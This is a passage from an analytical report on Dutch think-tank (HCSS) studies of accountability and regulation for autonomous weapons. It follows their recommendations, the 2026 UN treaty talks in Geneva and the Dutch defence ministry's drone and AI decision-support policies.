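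- **Legal personhood.** The European Parliament suggested a form of "electronic" personhood for civilian robots, mainly to make it easier to claim compensation from companies. A legal person normally has to be able to exercise its rights and undergo legal sanctions, which makes little sense for a missile.

Chavannes and Arkhipov-Goyal conclude that no existing body of law "fully suffices" and that armed forces should build accountability into their own institutions. Their model is the "system of control" that Australia presented at the UN weapons talks in March 2019. It places checks at every stage, from the legal framework through design and training to the use of force. They value it because it makes clear who is responsible for what. But they say it is too early to conclude that the system solves the problem, because states may not be able to control private manufacturers that closely,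 and self-learning software may not fit the model.

The study also changes the meaning of accountability, which inside an institution is mainly a duty to explain and justify one's conduct. A perfect record might show that every official had followed the rules and that a family had died anyway. The relatives would then get an explanation but no trial, and they might not be compensated.

### The second study and its workshop

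Chavannes and colleagues survey what others had proposed and place it along a life cycle of production, proliferation, deployment and use.

| Type of solution | Proposals | Main difficulties |
|---|---|---|
| Framework | Meaningful human control; accountability systems such as Australia's | Countries disagree about what control means, and people may only oversee a fast machine without controlling it |
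| Legal | Total ban; better legal reviews; war torts; legal personhood; contracts with private companies | Most need new agreements or legislation |
| Technological | Codes of conduct for engineers; explainable AI; ethical goals; an "ethical governor" | Programmers have to turn open-ended legal principles into code |

The ethical governor is a separate program that checks each intended attack, first against IHL and then against the operational orders. If the attack fails either check, the program stops the weapon from locking on to the target. Chavannes and colleagues recognise that this does not remove the original difficulty, because somebody still has to write proportionality into the program.

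Two of the other technical proposals offer less than they seem to. The study's example of explainable AI is software that reports 99.9% certainty that an object looks like a face, but users cannot tell from that number how the software reached its result. The proposal for ethical goals relies on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's idea that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any goal. That is a reason not to expect good goals from an intelligent machine, but it gives engineers no method for building them in.

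Chavannes and colleagues are cautious about a total ban. They accept that it could solve the problems of public conscience, accountability and the use of force. But they also argue that machines might one day make more accurate and lawful decisions than people, that there is no agreed definition, and that states fear new treaties would hold back innovation. They therefore consider it more feasible to improve existing regimes. Their objections mostly concern what states will accept. Only the point about better machines suggests that a ban would be wrong, and it does not rule out a ban that covers only some weapons or that states can later revise.

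At the workshop on 2 December 2019, HCSS discussed the proposals with experts from ministries, armed forces, non-governmental organisations, industry and research. "Many participants" said the relevant law already exists and the main task is to clarify how it applies and get countries to obey it. The workshop is weak evidence that existing law is enough, because the study gives no numbers and describes no dissent, and because the two leading questions concerned missing solutions and feasibility.

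Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires states to check whether a new weapon would be unlawful in some or all circumstances, but compliance is poor. Only a few states have formalised such reviews, and even the Netherlands struggles to adapt its own to autonomous weapons. It is unclear whether reviewers must also examine unarmed software that helps to find targets. Programs that learn are hard to evaluate in trials, and if one changes after approval, the reviewers have not fully assessed the version in use.

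Five of the study's ten recommendations concern Dutch policy. The government should publish and update guidelines on how IHL applies, set standards and codes of conduct for companies, and keep testing whether contractors' products suit their military setting. It should also improve policymakers' technical knowledge, hiring experts if necessary, and bring soldiers, manufacturers and policymakers together.

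The other five recommendations are international. The Netherlands should promote compliance, especially with Article 36, turn its domestic standards into international ones, and share what it learns with other states and the public. It should also form a "coalition of the willing" to set standards and share the cost of checking the technology, and support an international network of experts. Standards matter because companies in many countries make the parts, and at the time China was leading work on facial recognition standards at the UN's telecommunication agency. The study's chart shows a gap in the regulation of proliferation, but none of the ten mentions exports.

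### Does existing law suffice?

The ethics study found that no body of law fully suffices, while the second study has a section headed "Existing regulation suffices but requires tailored application". HCSS's *New paper* (2020), which announced the second study, goes further and reports as a finding of the study that the current regime suffices, but adds that it needs strengthening. The announcement is dated 3 February 2020, five months after the ethics study came out.

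The two conclusions are partly about different things. Chavannes and Arkhipov-Goyal considered who could be held responsible after unlawful harm, while the workshop discussed rules of conduct, such as IHL, export controls and technical standards. A country can have a clear law against attacking civilians and still be unable to convict anyone when an autonomous weapon does so.

This resolves only part of the conflict. Chavannes and colleagues restate most of the accountability problems from the first study and suggest that states could compensate victims while they build enough trust to agree on rules, but none of the ten recommendations includes this idea. Better legal reviews would prevent some unlawful attacks but would not settle who is responsible for the rest. According to the second study, it is also unclear whether and how autonomous weapons can comply with IHL, so existing law is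 sufficient only if governments first agree on what it requires.

Campaigners want a treaty to settle the matter. Human Rights Watch has argued for a ban that would leave firing decisions to humans, whose judgements it believes are more accurate and humane. PAX objects to machines deciding whom to kill. A treaty could meet that objection, but stricter compliance with existing rules could not, because a machine that obeyed them all would still be making that decision. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that campaigners also want rules before the weapons become too common to regulate easily. Activists say that armed drones able to strike targets independently are already in use in a few conflict zones.

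The main objection to a ban on autonomous weapons is that the countries building the most advanced ones may not join. Most countries joined the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines even though the United States and Russia did not, but five countries that border Russia have since withdrawn. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons could set a standard for many armies, but its members would face the same pressure to withdraw if an enemy used such weapons against them.

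### The Dutch position and the Geneva decision

In their 2021 report, the two Dutch advisory councils, AIV and CAVV, recommended a ban on fully autonomous weapons and regulation of partially autonomous ones. This went further than the second HCSS study, which relied mainly on existing law. In 2022 the Netherlands and six other European countries proposed a similar division at the UN talks.

In September 2026, an expert group chaired by a Dutch diplomat reached consensus on a text. The Netherlands welcomed the text as a significant breakthrough, according to The Hague Insider's *Consensus in Geneva* (2026). Magnus Løvold, writing for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, considered it heavily watered down. The Dutch welcome shows support for the process but does not commit the Netherlands to binding rules.

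Support for such rules was broad by then. During the November conference in Geneva, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of a legally binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). Seven countries, not including the Netherlands, proposed negotiating a treaty. Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, describes the Peruvian ambassador's compromise of fifteen days of negotiation in each of 2027 and 2028. But the conference decides by consensus, so any country can block an agreement.

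On 21 November the states agreed to "elaborate" an instrument by 2028, but did not decide whether it would be binding. According to Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, the text changed overnight. Russia refused the word "negotiate", a "protocol" became an "instrument", and a reference to "prohibitions and restrictions" disappeared. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, called the result a significant achievement, though she acknowledged that people could view it positively or negatively.

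The negotiators also argued about whether the instrument should mainly clarify existing law and add new rules only "where necessary". The HCSS workshop had recommended clarification seven years earlier. Clarifying the law could help armies that want to comply, but it would not close the accountability gap unless states also agreed who is responsible for a machine's unlawful attack.

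## What should the Dutch armed forces change, and what have they done since?

Chavannes and Arkhipov-Goyal ended the 2019 ethics study with seventeen recommendations, seven strategic and ten operational, for the Dutch government, the Ministry of Defence, the army and other countries' forces. None has a deadline, a budget or a named office responsible for carrying it out, so whether the ministry has followed one is often a matter of judgement.

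### Ethics before the prototype

The central recommendation is "ethics by design", which means the army should address ethical requirements when it chooses a use for a system and designs it, instead of waiting until deployment. The ministry would write guidelines for these stages, based on IHL and Article 36.

Design choices limit what anyone can fix later. Suppose the army wants a robot to guard a camp at night. If the robot has only a thermal camera, it may be unable to tell a rifle from a spade, and no instruction to the troops will change that. During design, the army could still add a sensor, leave off the weapon or limit the robot to raising the alarm.

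Several other recommendations support this one, including automating selectively, using software that operators can follow, and involving operators in design and testing. The army should also hire or consult experts and study how other states test their robots.

The study leaves the hardest part, setting numerical thresholds, to the ministry. It gives no limit, for example, on how often a guard robot may mistake a civilian for an attacker. Without such numbers, a designer cannot tell whether a prototype is good enough.

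### Who answers for the contractor's code?

Chavannes and Arkhipov-Goyal want the ministry and its contractors to divide legal and moral responsibility for accidents, failures, malfunctions and misuse. If a supply robot injures a soldier, a contract might make the company liable for a faulty update and the army liable for driving the robot on untested terrain. A contract can settle compensation and repairs, but it cannot free the parties of moral responsibility. They also call for a "culture of shared accountability" among everyone involved. Unless each participant has clear duties, such a culture could make it easier for them to blame each other.

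Bianca Torossian, Frank Bekkers and Klaudia Klonowska examine these relationships further in the fourth chapter of the capstone by Rademaker and colleagues. Civilian companies lead in much of the technology, and the army develops it with them in a spiral, in which they build a version, try it, revise the requirements and build again. The manufacturer's role shrinks after the hand-over in an ordinary purchase, but the manufacturer of software that keeps changing stays involved for years. The hand-over agreement therefore has to settle who services the system, who updates it and who is responsible for its failures.

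The chapter recommends, as one option, a licence under which the developer keeps ownership and handles upgrades and quality checks. It acknowledges that the company's interests may then conflict with national security. For instance, a company could stop supporting an old version that troops still depend on. The chapter also advises the army to build long relationships with suppliers while remaining able to leave one that performs badly. This is difficult because the supplier that knows a system best is also the hardest to replace. The proposed remedies include competitions and tax relief to attract new firms, financial rewards for safer designs, and audits to stop partners from reselling the technology.

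They also want soldiers, engineers and politicians to adopt a "Formula 1 mindset", meaning the shared urgency of a racing team. The comparison leaves out the officials from outside the team who check whether its car is legal. Military projects need such outsiders too, and the three authors themselves list a lack of independent reviewers among the risks of working with many contractors.

### Retraining and common standards

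The study advises the army and its contractors to issue training manuals to operators, supervisors and commanders when a system enters service, and again after any update that substantially changes how it behaves or decides. Somebody has to judge which changes are substantial, and the contractor knows the code best but has an interest in calling a change minor, because retraining takes time and money.

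An army could run the old and new versions through the same test missions and require retraining if their choices differ too often. That would catch many changes, though not those that appear only in unfamiliar conditions.

The study also recommends that technologically advanced allies agree on standards for training with robots and for deploying and operating them together. A common standard could require the lender of a system, such as the Danish robots in the 2019 scenario, to share test results and the conditions under which the weapon fires. Allies may be reluctant to share this information because an enemy could exploit it.

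### Can an army program its rules of engagement?

Chavannes and Arkhipov-Goyal want designers to build the fundamental rules of engagement and the principles of IHL into a system, and to leave its architecture open so that commanders can add rules for a particular mission. They also want units to get more or less freedom depending on how autonomous their systems are. For example, a remotely controlled gun might follow much the same rules as a soldier, while an autonomous one might be allowed to attack only incoming missiles.

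Some rules are easy to program, such as a time limit or a ban on firing inside a certain area, which requires a map and a reliable position. The law is much harder to program because its terms depend on context. Hospitals, for example, have special protection but can lose it if fighters use them to harm the enemy, and even then the attacker normally has to give a warning first. A program would have to recognise the misuse, judge whether the defenders had had enough time to respond to the warning, and weigh the danger to the patients still inside.

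A programmer can avoid all this by forbidding any attack on a listed hospital. Such a rule is stricter than the law and fairly safe to put into code, but it protects only the hospitals on the list. Software can therefore enforce limits that people have already set, but this does not give it the judgement that a commander needs under IHL. The open architecture also lets an officer change how the weapon behaves by loading new rules, perhaps hours before a mission, but the recommendation does not specify who tests the result.

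The army should also determine command responsibility before every deployment, and decide who may start, use and shut down the system. An order could name one officer who approves the launch, sets the area and duration, and can call off the mission, so that it is clear afterwards who was in charge. But command responsibility in criminal law requires the ability to prevent harm, and naming an officer does not provide it. An officer who has never seen the test results would mostly be taking the blame for harm they were poorly placed to prevent.

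### Openness, and a talk in the European Parliament

The study recommends that the ministry and the army tell the public about their research into and use of robotic and autonomous systems, partly to move the debate beyond "killer robots". This is close to public relations, and openness would be more useful if it also covered unwelcome facts, such as failed tests and how much autonomy an armed system has.

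After the study came out, Chavannes spoke about the subject to European lawmakers at a workshop that the Socialists and Democrats held in the European Parliament. According to HCSS, Chavannes explained what autonomy and "intelligence" mean in military systems and how to consider accountability at all times. The European Union was preparing AI legislation, and Chavannes urged the audience to legislate for the society they want to live in as well as the current one.

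That is good advice for a field where technology changes faster than the law, but people disagree about what kind of society they want, as the dispute over a ban on autonomous weapons shows. The EU's AI Act, which followed in 2024, exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes, so it left the questions Chavannes raised largely to national governments.

### What the Dutch forces have done

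The army's robotics unit began experimenting in 2019 with two unmanned ground vehicles, the THeMIS and the Mission Master. It later sent an infantry platoon with combat versions to Lithuania as part of a NATO deployment. The unit works closely with the 13th Light Brigade, so soldiers take part in development much as the study advised. The study mentions the first trials, so it cannot have prompted them.

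The unit is developing self-driving vehicles and software that helps operators recognise targets. Army policy requires meaningful human control over such systems. One reason for autonomous driving is that a vehicle can keep going when jamming cuts its link to the operator, but the operator then cannot intervene.

*Defence Vision 2035*, published in 2020, committed the ministry to using AI and semi-autonomous systems under meaningful human control, with attention to ethics and law. This matches the HCSS advice but is weak evidence that HCSS influenced the ministry. Meaningful human control was already in the 2015 advice to the government, and the recommendations in the capstone's last chapter were meant to align with the coming *Vision*.

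The ministry's data science and AI strategy for 2023–2027 comes closest to ethics by design. It makes ethics, safety and security part of the design process and provides for guidelines on documenting how an algorithm works and the choices its makers made. ELSA Lab Defence, a research consortium on the ethical, legal and societal aspects of military AI, has been studying how to include such requirements in specifications and purchases, and when a simpler model might be better than a more accurate one that is harder to explain. The lab's main case is cognitive warfare, which targets how people think and perceive, so its results may not apply easily to armed robots. Tim Sweijs, the research director of HCSS, sits on the lab's advisory board.

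The Netherlands also started REAIM, a series of international summits on responsible military AI, with the first in The Hague in 2023. HCSS hosts a related global commission, GC REAIM, which HCSS analyst Sofia Romansky coordinates. In a lecture in February 2026, Romansky called for institutional safeguards that help people work well with AI systems, which is close to what the ethics study recommended. HCSS is therefore involved in two of the main Dutch projects on responsible military AI, but this does not show that the ministry adopted any particular recommendation.

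### Drones and Palantir in 2025 and 2026

More recent policy puts more weight on speed. The Dutch Ministry of Defence's *Defence Strategy for Industry and Innovation 2025-2029* (2025) calls for faster scale-up and for companies, researchers and the armed forces to work together. The ministry's *Defensienota 2026* (2026), the letter that presented its defence white paper, describes unmanned systems and short innovation cycles as important features of the future force, with people still at its core.

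In *Materieelprojecten* (2026), a letter to parliament of 2 July, the Dutch Ministry of Defence says it will spend more than €150 million on long-range drone weapons between 2027 and 2031 and set up an army unit to test and use them. It will also develop battlefield drone software with the Dutch company Intelic. Military units will work directly with companies, and engineers have already adapted equipment just behind the "front" during exercises. This follows the HCSS advice to involve users early, and it goes further than the trials of 2019.

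For drones, the ministry will ask companies for an operational effect, such as stopping an incoming drone, rather than a specific product, and will keep developing the product with them for years. This gives companies more freedom in design, so ethics by design will depend on whether the ministry also specifies what they must avoid. The letter mentions milestones agreed in advance, but nothing about ethics or human control. According to the letter, the Netherlands has limited room to test drones with explosives or under GPS jamming, and the ministry hopes to use a training area in Latvia.

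Cooperation with allies has advanced mainly on the technical side, through two steps that do not settle how allied troops should train with each other's robots. In October 2025 the Netherlands joined an American programme for autonomous aircraft that fighter pilots direct from their own cockpits (ASDNews, *Defence Joins US Initiative on Unmanned Air Systems*, 2025). The Dutch Ministry of Defence (2026) told members of parliament that the programme's open architecture would still allow the ministry to develop software to Dutch or European standards. A NATO board also began work in 2023 on a certification standard for responsible AI.

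The Dutch Ministry of Defence also relies on AI that helps commanders make sense of data. In the ministry's *Tweesporenbeleid ‘AI-Decision Support System’* (2026), State Secretary for Defence Derk Boswijk called such software an "operational necessity" and acknowledged that the American company Palantir dominates the market. The ministry will keep using Palantir's software until a European system is ready, which it expects in mid-2028.

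Until then, only screened Palantir employees with Dutch nationality may access the network, the data stay in the Netherlands, and the company's staff take no part in operations or exercises. These safeguards protect Dutch control over the data but don't address the main concern of the ethics study, that an officer might trust a wrong recommendation. The plan to replace Palantir responds to a danger described in the capstone's fourth chapter, dependence on one supplier.

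The ministry's record on openness is mixed. It publishes its plans and many of the sums involved, but the Dutch Ministry of Defence (2026) withheld the numbers and delivery times of new counter-drone systems because disclosing them could harm its operations. When senators from the Socialist Party asked about secrecy in a fast-growing budget, Yeşilgöz-Zegerius and Boswijk (2026), in *Antwoorden op schriftelijke vragen over de Ontwerpbegroting over het DMF (K)*, replied that the ministry always weighs transparency and democratic control against security. There are good reasons to keep delivery dates secret, but it is harder to justify leaving the public unsure how much autonomy a weapon may have.

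| Recommendation | Dutch practice | Adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics by design | Part of the AI strategy, absent from the July 2026 drone letter | Partial |
| Early involvement of users | Units develop and test systems with companies | Largely adopted |
| Realistic testing | Trials in Lithuania and plans for Latvia, but limited room at home | Partial |
| Contracts that assign responsibility | Long contracts with milestones, no published rule on who answers for harm | Little evidence |
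| Retraining after major updates | Continuous updates planned, no retraining rule in the July letter | No evidence |
| Common standards with allies | Open architecture and NATO certification work | Partial |
| Rules of engagement in software | Nothing in the summer 2026 letters | No evidence |
| Command responsibility fixed in advance | Nothing in the summer 2026 letters | No evidence |
| Openness to the public | Plans public, some details secret | Partial |

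Armed forces rarely publish their rules of engagement or training instructions, so "no evidence" does not mean that the army does nothing. Where a recommendation was adopted, HCSS was not necessarily the cause. The drone letter, the letter on decision support and Boswijk's main speech on military AI do not cite the institute. But army officers reviewed the ethics study and sat on the project's sounding board, so its ideas may have reached the army without a citation.

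### Ukraine and the pressure to move faster

In a 2022 speech published by the Dutch Ministry of Defence, the chief of defence, General Onno Eichelsheim, said he expected China to have weapons that can operate fully autonomously in every domain within about fifteen years, and that "lagging behind is not an option in this race". He still wanted to keep the human ethical dimension, and argued that if opponents ignored it, the Netherlands would have to be faster elsewhere. In the Dutch parliament, a speaker for the liberal party VVD praised the focus on human control but warned against naivety, because Russia and Ukraine were both already using AI in their war.

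In a speech at the Vatican in August 2026, Boswijk gave the fullest account of what the war in Ukraine has changed. The government's website, Rijksoverheid, published the speech in full. Boswijk had visited an underground Ukrainian command post where AI systems processed live drone video, identified possible targets and calculated the chance of success. The staff put the average cost of killing a Russian soldier at $969, compared with about $58,000 for Russia to recruit, train, equip and deploy one. During the two-hour visit, a counter on the wall rose from 140 dead to 211.

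Boswijk concluded from the visit that AI helps a smaller democracy defend itself, and he would gladly send robots into the trenches if more Dutch soldiers came home as a result. But the time between finding a target and striking it has shrunk from hours to seconds, and he also saw a danger of "humans being quietly pushed out of military decision making". He wanted clear legal rules, so that soldiers do not get into trouble for breaking an unclear code.

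Boswijk said that the Dutch government wants to keep humans "in the loop", but did not specify whether they must approve each strike or may set the limits beforehand, as in the 2015 Dutch advice. Approving each strike would either take longer than a few seconds or become a formality. He also said that the work of turning the REAIM principles into usable criteria for soldiers was unfinished.

The ministry has set a target for the use of uncrewed systems. According to Monocle's *Dutch seek to dronify military using lessons from Ukraine*, Eichelsheim wants them to produce more than half of all operational effects within five years. De Wijk (2026), in *The Ministry of Defence’s memorandum is particularly vague*, a column on the HCSS website, found it unclear how the armed forces would reach the target. Members of parliament's defence committee asked what the target means, how the ministry will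 measure it, how autonomously unmanned systems may operate and what role people will have (vaste commissie voor Defensie, *Totaallijst feitelijke vragen Defensienota 2026*, 2026). A target that counts effects rewards commanders for using uncrewed systems, regardless of how well people control them.

The argument for speed is strong where delay can get people killed, and faster updates can also make weapons safer. The faulty Patriot computer, for example, needed its patch sooner. But new versions may arrive faster than the army can test them and retrain its operators. The ministry could use the milestones in its drone contracts to let small repairs through quickly and require new tests and training whenever an update changes how a weapon finds or selects its targets.
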